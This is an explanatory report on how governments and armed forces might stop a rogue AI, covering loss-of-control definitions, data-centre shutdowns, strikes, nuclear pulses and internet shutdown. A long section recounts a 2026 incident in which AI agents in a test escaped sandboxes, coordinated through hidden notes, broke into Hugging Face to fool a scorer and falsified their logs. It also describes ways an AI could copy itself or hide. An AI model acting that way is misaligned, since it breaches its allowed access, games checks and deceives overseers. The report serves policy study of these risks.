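# Using military force against rogue AI, and whether armed forces should adopt autonomous AI late

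## What is a rogue AI, and why would armed force matter?

A rogue AI is an artificial intelligence system that acts in ways its developers and users did not intend and that is outside human control. Most research on the danger is about preventing it through better training, testing and monitoring. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, found very little work on what to do once a system is outside human control. Only police or armed forces could carry out some of the possible measures, such as storming or bombing a data centre. Armed forces are also adopting AI for intelligence, planning and weapons, which raises the question of how much authority they should give it and how early. Evidence on the extreme cases comes mostly from analysis and tabletop exercises, in which officials or experts play through an invented crisis.

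### Loss of control, misalignment and takeover

Loss of control occurs when an AI system comes to operate outside human control, but definitions differ. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, reserves the term for cases in which systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), is broader. It covers risks from people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", whether or not they could later regain it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* considers only whether the human operator can still prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does.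 An operator can lose control in this sense while a government still has it, for instance because the police can cut the power to the building. Force would be relevant in such cases, where the operator has failed but someone else might still control the system.

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, placed twelve scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity and persistence, and used them to define three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" causes some harm and is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult to contain, perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. Armed force is plausibly useful mainly in the bounded cases, since a deviation hardly calls for it and a strict loss by definition cannot be remedied. Stix and colleagues concede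 that the boundaries are rough, and they used economic damage as a proxy for both axes. Officials could not easily tell during an incident which degree they were facing.

One common explanation of how an AI could go rogue is misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals that differ from those its developers or users intended. Developers shape a model's goals through training instead of writing them out, and training can go wrong in more than one way. Trainers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but no better at being right. A system may also learn the wrong goal from sound rewards. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place, and when they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went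 to the old spot. Neither of these systems was rogue, because the researchers could still stop and retrain them. Stix and colleagues argue that control could also fail through malfunctions, even if researchers solved the alignment problem.

The most extreme case is AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting power over people, who can no longer remove them. A rogue AI may be far less powerful than that. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) takes a grave view of the danger in general but accepts that some self-copying systems might spread widely while remaining far from capable of large-scale harm. People could also lose control without any system breaking out, as institutions come to rely on AI for more and more decisions. Armed forces would have no target in this case, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control.

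Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Bengio and colleagues report that some consider it implausible, while others think even extinction is a plausible result. In February 2026, before that summer's incidents with AI agents, Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

### Malfunction, misuse and state weapons

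To the victim of an attack, a rogue AI might look much like several other problems that call for a different response, the most familiar being an ordinary malfunction. A targeting program that mistakes a bus for a troop carrier may kill people, but its operators can switch it off, and it does nothing to stop them. Human Rights Watch (2023), in a review of US policy on autonomous weapons, notes that the policy's list of possible causes of failure includes human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. Such failures differ from a rogue AI in degree. Bengio and colleagues class loss of control as a type of malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, but distinguish it because the AI would need greater capabilities and would use them to undermine oversight.

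In a case of misuse, a person directs the AI and intends the harm, so the state can go after that person. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) distinguishes malicious use from rogue AI by cause, which is intentional in malicious use and internal to the AI in rogue AI. The distinction is less clear when someone deliberately releases an agent that nobody can recall, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists among the routes to loss of control. Arresting that person would not stop the agent, and the authorities would then face a rogue AI, whatever its origin.

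An AI drone that attacks what its government wants it to attack is under control, and its victims can direct protests, threats or retaliation at that government. The drone would count as rogue only if the government lost the ability to direct or stop it.

### What an AI system physically consists of

The core of an AI system is a file of numbers called weights, which the developer adjusts during training until the model produces useful output. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run a copy. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026), a working copy also needs application code (the program that passes inputs to the model and acts on its outputs) and a runtime environment (the supporting software on the machine). Large models run on specialised chips called accelerators, the best known of which is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Data centres house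 thousands of these chips, supply them with electricity and connect them to outside networks.

Gruetzemacher calls the things an AI needs to keep running its "survival dependencies". He lists data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production facilities and power supply, roughly in order of how much harm shutting each one down would do to people. In his account, an advanced AI would need all five to function globally, though some of them might be enough to keep it running locally. The robots and production facilities matter in the long run because chips fail and power stations need repair, and an AI without willing human helpers would need machines to do that work.

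Copying the weights changes the problem of stopping an AI because training a model takes far more hardware than running it. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, writes that a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but that a single cluster of a few GPUs can then run it. A government that wants to prevent such a model from being trained can look for a huge building with a large electricity supply, but once the model exists, the government may have to look for something the size of a cupboard. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models, which anyone can download, at about one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive or to send over a one-gigabit internet connection in a little over two hours.

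Destroying the known copies would therefore accomplish little unless someone could show that there were no others. Barnett regards verifiable deletion as an unsolved problem even when the developer is honest, because ordinary training spreads copies across many chips and saves many intermediate versions. Verification would be harder still if the AI resisted its own removal. Gruetzemacher imagines one that splits its weights among ordinary consumer devices, along with a small program that restarts it when the news suggests that the emergency is over. He acknowledges that such a copy might be extremely slow.

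A model's weights do nothing on a disk until something loads them onto suitable chips, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware than smaller ones. Bengio and colleagues reported that models could not yet reliably complete key steps of replication, such as passing the identity checks of companies that rent out computing power. In at least one laboratory study, however, researchers presented code and weights to a model as its own, and it copied them to new servers when it had the opportunity.

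It is also unclear whether many copies of a rogue AI would be one opponent or many. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a work on legal liability, raises the possibility that each copy is a separate agent with goals that concern only itself, so one copy's success or failure would not matter to another. Such copies might cooperate poorly, but a force sent to stop them would still have to deal with every one, because a single survivor could start the spread again.

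### Three situations

What force could achieve depends on where the AI runs and what it can move. The most favourable case is an AI that runs only on its developer's known servers. The staff can stop the programs or cut the power, and a government can order them to do so or send in the police. Soldiers become relevant only if the developer refuses and can resist the police, or if the servers are in a country whose government will not act. The difficulty is that there is little time to act. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short phase in which a highly capable system has escaped its controls but still depends on computers that people can identify, and has not yet established itself elsewhere.

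After that phase, copies may be running on many machines in several countries. Some of the machines would belong to cloud companies, which can inspect their own equipment, and others might belong to firms and households that don't know what they are hosting. No government has authority over all of them, so, as Gruetzemacher observes, the response would require states either to coordinate or to violate other states' sovereignty. He considers a swarm of even modestly capable agents hard to eradicate because they are everywhere and keep replicating. Barnett expects that a dangerous system that can acquire computers, copy itself and adapt to shutdown attempts could be extraordinarily difficult to stop.

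In the remaining situation, the AI controls robots, drones or weapons, either because it broke into them or because their owners had already connected it to them. An AI that commands armed drones may be able to keep a technician away from a power switch. Without such machines, an AI has no direct way to do this, though it can still do harm over networks and deceive or pay people to act for it. This situation can occur together with either of the others. For example, an AI confined to a single known building is a poor target for an air strike if it also runs the air defences around it.

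### How much authority machines have in armed forces

Whether an AI could come to direct weapons depends partly on how much authority armed forces have already given to machines. Military writers usually describe that authority by a person's place in the "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. For example, a drone finds a vehicle and waits for its operator's consent before it fires. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person supervises and can intervene. With the human out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the machine's actions once it is running.

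An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This is close to the definition in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, the US Department of Defense directive that governs such weapons. As DefenseScoop (2023) reported, the directive's definition includes weapons that operators can override, known as on-the-loop systems. The 2023 version dropped the word "human" before "operator", but a second AI supervising the weapon would not count as an operator because, as Human Rights Watch notes, the directive defines an operator as a person.

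The directive is less strict than many people suppose. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from a Washington research institute, found that the version in force when it was written neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop. That version did require a demanding senior review, but it exempted some systems, including cyber weapons. The Department of Defense requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", without specifying what is appropriate. Just Security, a law and policy journal, complained in 2026, while a further update was pending, that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning and that people routinely confuse the narrower terms.

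Weapons are only one use of AI in armed forces. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, object to arguments about military AI in general because the systems do such different things. Some systems advise, such as decision support software, which has existed since the 1970s and now sifts satellite images and intercepted messages or recommends targets. MetaConstellation, a product of the US company Palantir, combines data from satellites, radar and social media and, according to Palantir, answers questions in plain English. Other systems plan, by ranking courses of action, organising supplies or helping to develop tactics. Others act, by guiding a weapon over the last stretch to its target when it loses contact with its operator, conducting a whole engagement or coordinating a swarm.

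When an AI only advises, a human still makes the final decision, at least formally. Wood and colleagues report the common objection that such systems encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. If an officer has a few seconds to review each proposed target and approves nearly all of them, the software has largely made the choices. An AI that supplied false information could similarly misdirect soldiers who carry no autonomous weapons.

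A developer's off switch, a court order and a police raid all work only if someone can enforce them against resistance, and a state's last means of enforcement is its armed forces. Armed forces can serve as a last safeguard only if the AI they are supposed to stop does not control them. An AI could have that control without operating any weapons. If it ran a force's communications, wrote its plans or supplied the information its commanders rely on, it might keep the force from arriving at all. The argument that armed forces should be among the last institutions to hand decisions to autonomous AI starts from the need to prevent such control.

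## Could a government find a rogue AI and shut down its hardware?

A government would normally have milder measures to try before using armed force against a rogue AI. The developer can stop the program, cloud companies can suspend accounts, engineers can close network connections, and the site's staff or the electricity company can cut the power. If none of that works, police or soldiers can seize the building, or an air force can bomb it. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, judge that shutting down an AI is technically fairly simple while it runs only in data centres, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down one that had spread widely across personal computers. Either way, somebody must first notice the problem and work out which machines to stop. An incident at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 gives some idea of how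 long that can take.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could break into software. It ran them as agents, copies that each worked through a task alone over many steps, using tools such as a command line. Each agent was supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. The test, ExploitGym, asked agents to exploit a flaw in a program and bring back a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. Agents that were stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat. They left notes for one another in Artifactory, a service OpenAI had provided for downloading software packages, and exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts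 AI models and datasets.

The independent account comes from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The three worked for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Most of the agents seemed to be looking for information about the test's automated scorer in order to fool it. They had already worked out how to produce the hidden data but wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it.

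According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents went from first running code on a single Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. They also took credentials and private source code. But the harm to customers was limited, since the only customer content they reached was five datasets that appeared to concern tests of this kind, as Schneier noted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

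OpenAI had missed several chances to notice. An agent left the first note on May 12, and later that month an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network. The staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and found the message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. About a week later the agents' traffic overloaded Artifactory, and responders discovered that agents had made themselves administrators of it. OpenAI took Artifactory offline, revoked the credentials and rebuilt the service, but those leading the response did not understand why the message board mattered. Cyber tests resumed on July 7, and by the end of the next day agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

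Hugging Face discovered the break-in first. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, credited the company's own monitoring, which uses a language model to help sort security alerts. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement but did not know which model was behind it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. On July 19 an alert about unusual activity on its own systems led OpenAI to the agents, and on July 20 its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with an outside company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. OpenAI therefore learned of its agents' actions a week after the attack ended and ten weeks after the first note. In *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, Forlini (2026) concluded from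 OpenAI's report that the company's monitoring had been inadequate.

Ordinary technical measures ended the incident without force. Many of the agents stopped at once early on July 12. Wijk and colleagues could not establish why, but they suspected that an external process had killed the agents, according to MINT Research's summary of their findings, *Inside the 1,200-agent operation that attacked Hugging Face*. Hugging Face shut out the rest on July 13. It also had the cloud company Modal lock them out of a customer's server that they had been using as a base. MINT Research says that detection did not end the attack, which is hard to reconcile with Hugging Face's account of finding the intruder, closing the flaws and replacing the stolen credentials. At OpenAI, agents were still breaking into the company's own systems on July 19, and stopped only when staff shut down the test.

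This evidence has limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and looked mainly at the agents' behaviour between July 7 and July 13. OpenAI's own investigation was outside their remit, so the evidence for how OpenAI detected and contained the agents comes largely from the company itself. The agents also differed from the rogue AI that most worries researchers, because they were trying to pass a test and do not appear to have been trying to survive. On Stix and colleagues' scale, the episode was probably closer to a deviation than to a bounded loss of control. An AI trying to hide would presumably have been harder to notice than hundreds of agents whose traffic had already crashed a server.

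### Stopping the program, closing accounts and cutting connections

A developer can usually act fastest because it controls the machines. In the first hours of July 20, OpenAI's responders terminated six groups of programs that the agents had created, removed 22 administrator accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. By July 23 staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the main model's family, and on July 25 OpenAI stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. But on July 29 it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had been running with little traffic. A cooperative developer with outside experts needed nine days to find the last known version on its own premises. A government that ordered a shutdown would depend on the developer's list of what was running, which might be incomplete.

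A shutdown order also fails if the developer does not think it necessary, as on June 27, or if it leaves behind something that later agents can use. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found a stolen signing key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to make themselves administrators again. No program had to keep running in the meantime. Responders who stop every agent therefore still have to find the keys, accounts and tools that new agents could use.

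Cloud companies and other hosts can close an account quickly once they have identified it. Barnett and colleagues propose that cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms check their customers' identities more strictly, to make it harder for a rogue AI to gather resources. In July the agents used existing accounts instead of opening new ones. One agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials exposed on the internet and shared them with the others. Strict checks on new customers would not have stopped this, and suspending a stolen account also locks out its owner.

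Whoever runs a network can cut a suspect machine off from it, and a government could order internet providers to disconnect a whole building. OpenAI's original isolation of its research systems failed because it had exceptions. Agents needed software packages, so OpenAI let them reach Artifactory, which could reach the internet. On one occasion, agents moved data by having a public screenshot service load a web page containing the information, then reading the text off the image. OpenAI responded by blocking all outbound traffic from the affected systems, and it later removed Artifactory from them. A complete disconnection would prevent such workarounds, but it would also stop legitimate work, so organisations are reluctant to keep one in place for long. The AI would also keep running inside the building, and any copies elsewhere would be unaffected.

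### Cutting the power and seizing the building

An AI cannot compute without electricity. Data centre staff can switch off its machines within minutes if they are willing and can reach the controls. An electricity company can disconnect the site from outside, but large data centres have batteries and generators and may keep running until the fuel runs out. A power cut also stops the services of every other customer in the building, though Gruetzemacher ranks the loss of data centres as less harmful to people than the loss of the power supply. Blacking out a whole region to reach an AI that has spread is far more drastic and belongs with the worldwide measures.

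If the owner refuses to switch off the hardware, police can enter the building, or soldiers can if the police cannot manage it. Within a state's own territory this might take hours or days, depending on how quickly officials can agree on what is happening, obtain authority and find technicians to go in with the officers. Barnett estimates that sending a model's weights takes about two hours, so an AI with access to its own weights and somewhere to send them could copy itself elsewhere before the officers arrived. A government would therefore do better to cut the network connections first.

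Seizing hardware has a great advantage over destroying it because investigators keep the evidence. OpenAI found the link to Hugging Face through credentials in files it had preserved from the agents' outside storage account. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server. If someone had destroyed those records to try to stop the attack, the companies might have taken much longer to realise they were investigating the same incident. Investigators would need the same kind of evidence to find out whether a rogue AI had sent copies of itself elsewhere.

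### Could an AI copy itself out of reach?

The measures described so far all work best when the AI runs in a known place. To leave, it would have to copy itself onto other computers. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tested models on the skills they would need to do this, and success rates rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The Institute cautioned that these controlled tests do not show that a model could replicate under real conditions, where companies check identities and defenders may be watching.

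The July incident is newer and took place on real systems, so it fills part of that gap. The agents escaped from their sandboxes, obtained other people's credentials and took administrator control of machines at another company. They also set up a program on Hugging Face's servers that fetched new commands every five seconds, so they could operate there remotely. An AI would need all these skills to replicate. But the agents moved only commands, credentials and data between companies. The models behind them kept running at OpenAI, so the agents stopped everywhere when OpenAI stopped the models.

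*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published by METR in 2024, describes a much worse case. It assumes that an AI would run outside any developer's control, earn or steal money, and spend it on computing power to run more copies of itself. The copies would hide well enough that the authorities could not shut them all down. Two years later, some of these assumptions look more plausible than others. The July agents gained access to computers without permission and pooled their work on a large scale, which supports the idea that AI systems could obtain resources they were never given. But they did not have to pay for their own computing or keep it running while others tried to shut it down, because OpenAI supplied it throughout.

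### Finding one server

Some arithmetic shows how much harder the search becomes once the weights are out. Suppose that a model has one trillion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) and that each takes up one byte. The weights then occupy 1,000 gigabytes, or one terabyte. Nvidia's H200, a widely used accelerator, has 141 gigabytes of memory, and manufacturers commonly put eight of them in one server:

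8 × 141 GB = 1,128 GB

One such server can therefore hold the whole model, with 128 gigabytes left for the data it is working on.

The site where a developer trained the model would look very different. Barnett's upper figure for training a frontier model was 100,000 GPUs. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, give planning figures for data centres that use the same type of eight-chip server. They fit four servers in a cabinet about as tall as a door, so 100,000 chips would fill 3,125 cabinets. With the space they allow for cabling, cooling and empty positions, the building would cover about 120,000 square feet (11,000 square metres). If each cabinet drew only 30 kilowatts, the bottom of their range for current AI equipment, the cabinets would need about 94 megawatts, not including cooling. Such a site would be hard to build without the electricity company, the builders and the chip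 supplier knowing about it.

A single copy of a rogue AI needs eight accelerators, which fill a quarter of one server cabinet. Every million accelerators could therefore hold 125,000 copies, and nearly all of those machines would be doing lawful work that looks much the same from outside as running a rogue AI. The number of places to search is also growing. Barnett and colleagues cited 2025 forecasts that AI-relevant computing power would rise tenfold in two years and a hundredfold by 2030.

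They suggest tracing a rogue AI by its internet address or with tools that recognise AI-written text, but warn that the search could be very difficult or effectively impossible. In July, an address would have led investigators to the wrong party first, because the agents routed their traffic through Modal's customer and various public web services. The agents still left enough traces for two companies to identify them within days once both were looking.

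The search would be easier if the AI wanted to do more than survive. One server can run only so many agents at a useful speed, so an AI that needed thousands of agents for a large operation would have to pay for or steal many more servers and connect them. Each step could expose it to a cloud company, a bank or an electricity supplier. An AI could avoid this risk by staying small or running slowly on household computers, but it would then be less able to do damage. A government might have more reason to fear a copy that stays dormant until the search ends, which Gruetzemacher considered possible.

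### What would a strike destroy?

A kinetic strike makes sense only if the authorities know where the AI is and cannot reach it by other means. The most likely target is a data centre that is in a country that refuses to act, or that is defended well enough to hold off a raid. An air force already in range might strike within hours of an order, but the effect would depend on what it hit.

A strike on the computer halls would destroy accelerators, along with any copy of the weights in their memory or on nearby disks. Replacing the chips could take many months if suppliers had none to spare. Hitting the substation that feeds the site would leave the chips and disks intact, and the AI could resume when generators started or engineers restored the supply. A strike could also target the cooling plant, since the dense equipment in AI data centres cannot run for long without it. Clancy and Naugle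 note that racks drawing more than about 100 kilowatts require liquid cooling. An operator might replace a damaged pump in days, but large transformers and chillers can take much longer to obtain. Strikes on power or cooling would therefore leave the AI in place but allow time for other measures.

Large commercial data centres have already been attacked at least once. Clancy and Naugle report that on March 1, 2026, Iran deliberately targeted two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and that debris from a downed drone damaged a third in Bahrain. The damage caused outages across the region. About a month later, Iran listed Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and other technology companies as possible military targets. It also threatened to destroy a $30 billion Stargate data centre in the Emirates, but did not do so. Clancy and Naugle conclude that cheap long-range drones can endanger very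 expensive buildings.

The Gulf attacks are much weaker evidence about stopping an AI. Iran was attacking companies' facilities in a conflict between states, and no program in those buildings was trying to survive. Clancy and Naugle do not say how long the outages lasted or when Amazon had repaired the sites, so their account cannot show how long a strike would disable an AI. Cloud companies also offer to store customers' data at several sites so that losing one building does not destroy it. This would protect a rogue AI's weights equally well if they were among that data.

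Even the developer might have good reason to keep a copy, because it needs the weights to study what went wrong. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the saved versions of the model family into restricted storage and removed the copies it could find elsewhere. But as long as the weights exist, somebody could steal them or run them again. Bombing the main computing site would not destroy an archive in another city.

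A strike would be most useful before the AI had copied itself, which is also when officials would have the least evidence that it was necessary. At the end of June, OpenAI's staff looked at an internal alert and decided that the run could continue. To strike then, a foreign government would have had to decide, with less information, that bombing a building was justified. If it was wrong, it would have killed people and attacked another state needlessly, but if it waited for proof, the AI might already have copied itself elsewhere. A later strike could still reduce the number of accelerators available to the AI, which would matter if the AI depended on a few large sites.

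### What governments lack

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examined how governments might respond to such an emergency. The paper, from the US policy research organisation RAND, found that governments and developers had no common framework for analysing loss of control and did not agree on which warning signs mattered most. Developers had no clear thresholds for deciding when an incident called for an emergency response. Detection relied mostly on the developers' own tests and monitoring, with little independent checking.

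Events in the summer of 2026 supported much of this. On June 27, the decision fell to whoever was on call, and an agreed threshold might have required them to stop the run or at least tell someone more senior. Somani and colleagues recommend that developers set and rehearse escalation rules, and that governments consider making companies report serious incidents. They also want governments to share information with developers and track computing resources. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains significant control over resources before anyone detects it. The agents gained administrator access 13 hours after first getting code onto Hugging Face's machines, so a report that took a day to reach a ministry would have come too late to prevent that. The attackers spread through Hugging Face's systems over a weekend, and the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one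 reaches a responder within minutes on any day.

Barnett and colleagues rated how technically ready each measure was. They saw no technological obstacle to tracking new chip shipments, inspecting data centres, or monitoring and restricting what happens in them. They gave low ratings to chips that report their own location and to the monitoring of consumer computers, which would matter most once an AI had spread. These are preliminary estimates from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for a halt to dangerous AI development, but they are consistent with the arithmetic. Governments mainly need to decide to register and inspect large sites, while for small ones they also lack the technology. Barnett and colleagues urge states to begin tracking AI hardware internationally soon, because the task will get harder the longer they wait.

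Governments would also need AI tools they could still use during the emergency. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the work because the records contained real attack code. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Wijk and colleagues had over a thousand very long transcripts to read and gave much of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. According to MINT Research, they could not rule out that it had lied to them or deliberately misled them. Some agents had also learned to falsify the logs of their own actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. A government deciding on a raid or a strike from such an analysis would want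 a second one, from a model with no connection to the suspected AI.

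## Could a state disable a rogue AI worldwide?

If a rogue AI had copied itself to computers in many countries, no government could list all the machines it needed to shut down. It would have to disable machines or networks indiscriminately, or send out other software to find the copies. In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025), a physical scientist at RAND, examined three ways of doing this: exploding nuclear weapons in space to damage electronics on the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing other AI programs against the rogue one. He found that none was likely to be reliable. In Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (Keating, 2026), he said that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without considering whether they would work.

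Vermeer assumed a very severe case in which the AI has spread around the world or soon will, and officials have already determined that it is a likely, imminent and catastrophic danger to people in general and to the survival of the US government. The AI can act in the physical world as well as over networks, and it can keep going without human maintenance. Vermeer considered only measures the United States might carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. He excluded kinetic strikes on power or computing facilities and high-powered microwave attacks because he thought they would be difficult to scale up to the whole globe. He also left out cutting the power to particular data centres and trying to deter or persuade the AI, though he expected such measures to matter in an overall plan. He describes the analysis as preliminary.

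### Nuclear explosions in space

A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces a burst of energy called a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP), which can damage electronics below. Gamma rays from the explosion knock electrons loose from the air, and the Earth's magnetic field bends the electrons' paths, which makes them give off a fast, intense radio pulse known as E1. A second component, E2, resembles lightning, and a slower one, E3, can damage power transmission lines and equipment. Vermeer concentrated on E1 because it is the most relevant to computers.

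E1 does its damage by inducing a voltage in anything that conducts electricity. The benchmark for its peak strength is 50,000 volts per metre, so a conductor one centimetre long would pick up 500 volts:

50,000 V/m × 0.01 m = 500 V

That can be enough to destroy small components permanently. Longer wires pick up more energy, so equipment attached to long cables is more vulnerable. A larger bomb would not help much, because the peak field levels off above a certain explosive yield.

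Buildings weaken the pulse. Vermeer cites a reduction of 20 decibels for a windowless building with metal siding. That is a tenfold cut in field strength, so 50,000 volts per metre outside would become 5,000 inside, and the same short conductor would pick up 50 volts instead of 500. Masonry and concrete provide less shielding, though still a significant amount, and many modern devices have some protection against static electricity. Vermeer suspects that the materials and designs of large computing facilities shield them especially well. A HEMP attack might therefore spare many accelerators while destroying less protected equipment elsewhere. An online commenter, voyantvoid, wondered whether attaching long cables to GPUs would make them easier to disable. Someone would have to fit the cables before the crisis, and an enemy state could then exploit the same weakness.

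The height of the explosion involves a trade-off, since a higher burst reaches more ground but with a weaker field. To produce the peak field on the ground, a weapon generally has to explode below 100 kilometres. The pulse may then cover more than a million square kilometres, but most of that area receives less than half the peak. Vermeer puts the area that receives more than three quarters of it at about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Iceland. He estimates that covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take 50 to 100 detonations. For the whole world he gives a deliberately extreme example, in which the attack has to cover a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land:

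150,000,000 km² × 0.10 = 15,000,000 km²

15,000,000 km² ÷ 100,000 km² per detonation = 150 detonations

The tenth is only an illustration, because nobody knows how much land a widespread AI's computers would occupy. On the same assumptions, covering all land would take 1,500 detonations. The number would be much smaller if weaker fields were enough or if the targets were a short list of data centres. The weapons could not all explode at once, because the pulse depends on the state of the atmosphere, which takes an unknown time to recover after each detonation. An AI that survived the first explosions might move its work elsewhere during that time.

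Past tests offer limited guidance on what an electromagnetic pulse would do to a modern data centre. In the 1962 Starfish Prime test, the United States exploded a 1.45-megaton bomb about 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The pulse knocked out streetlights and telephone service in Hawaii, according to Vox. But the bomb exploded at several times the maximum height Vermeer gives for peak field strength, and it affected the electronics of 1962, not modern equipment.

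Vermeer argues that HEMP would be a viable option only if four conditions all held:

- The pulse would have to disable enough of the electronics on which the AI depends. Nobody could establish this without setting off a real one.
- The United States would need enough weapons of suitable design, and the means to deliver them.
- The attack would have to do more harm to the AI's ability to threaten people than to people's ability to respond.
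- Other nuclear powers would have to refrain from retaliating against what would look to them like a first strike.

He thinks it extremely unlikely that all four would hold, particularly for a worldwide attack. Officials would find it very hard to judge whether the attack would harm the AI or people more. It could cut off electricity across whole regions, for the AI as well as for people. But if the AI had shielded robots or backup copies, people would have to face them without much of their own power, computing and communications. Vox points out that all of Vermeer's options also assume that humans still control the government and its military command systems. An AI that could block or alter orders to the missile forces could prevent a HEMP attack.

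### Shutting down the internet

An AI with copies on many machines needs a network to make more copies and to coordinate them. Shutting down the internet would interfere with both. Vermeer looked at three parts of the internet that a government might target.

One way to shut down the internet would be to disrupt its routing. The internet consists of many separately run networks, which use the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach. Routers choose a path for traffic from these announcements, and an error in them caused a massive outage at Facebook in 2021. In principle, the largest "backbone" companies could make most of the internet unreachable by withdrawing their routes together. But the US government would need to control nearly all of these companies at once, and Vermeer expects that most of them are based abroad. Monitoring systems would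 detect such a large disturbance, and other networks might automatically reverse or filter out the changes. A capable AI might also set up its own routes through smaller or private networks.

Another target is the domain name system, which translates the names that people type into the numerical addresses that machines use. Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of this system, through nearly 2,000 installations around the world. Vermeer considers this the easier target because nine of the twelve have their headquarters in the United States and the others are in allied countries (Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan). A shutdown would take effect slowly because other servers keep copies of the information they need, and Vermeer estimates that most lookups would fail only after about a day. If the AI had stored the numerical addresses, it might not need names at all, and could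 keep using the internet after people had lost most of their access.

The remaining approach is to disconnect the hardware. Networks meet in more than 1,000 buildings called exchange points, and undersea cables, of which more than 600 are active or planned, carry almost all traffic between continents. Vermeer judges that traffic is concentrated enough that disabling a small share of these sites could disrupt most of it, but some would always get through. Satellites, connections within countries and the private links of large technology companies would remain. A full disconnection would involve thousands of people at hundreds of sites and almost unanimous agreement between governments. Vox notes that suspected sabotage of cables has disrupted service on islands around Taiwan and in the Arctic, but a continent has far more connections than an island.

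Even a partial shutdown could slow the AI's spread. If it left the AI with a hundredth of a one-gigabit connection, sending a one-terabyte set of weights would take more than nine days instead of about two hours:

8,000,000 megabits ÷ 10 megabits per second = 800,000 seconds, or about 9.3 days

Messages between existing copies, like the notes that the Hugging Face attackers exchanged, are much smaller than the copies themselves, and even a slow satellite link can carry a lot of text. A partial shutdown would therefore do more to prevent new copies than to stop existing ones from working together.

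No form of shutdown would delete the AI. Copies could keep running on the computers they already occupied, and people would have to remove them by other means, without the internet to help them coordinate. Gruetzemacher, a peer reviewer of Vermeer's paper, therefore distinguishes containing an AI from neutralising it. If engineers restored the network while copies remained, the danger would return to roughly its previous level. He says the surest remedy would be to keep some restrictions in place indefinitely, perhaps until people had replaced the network and computing equipment. But he doubts anyone would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening humanity's survival.

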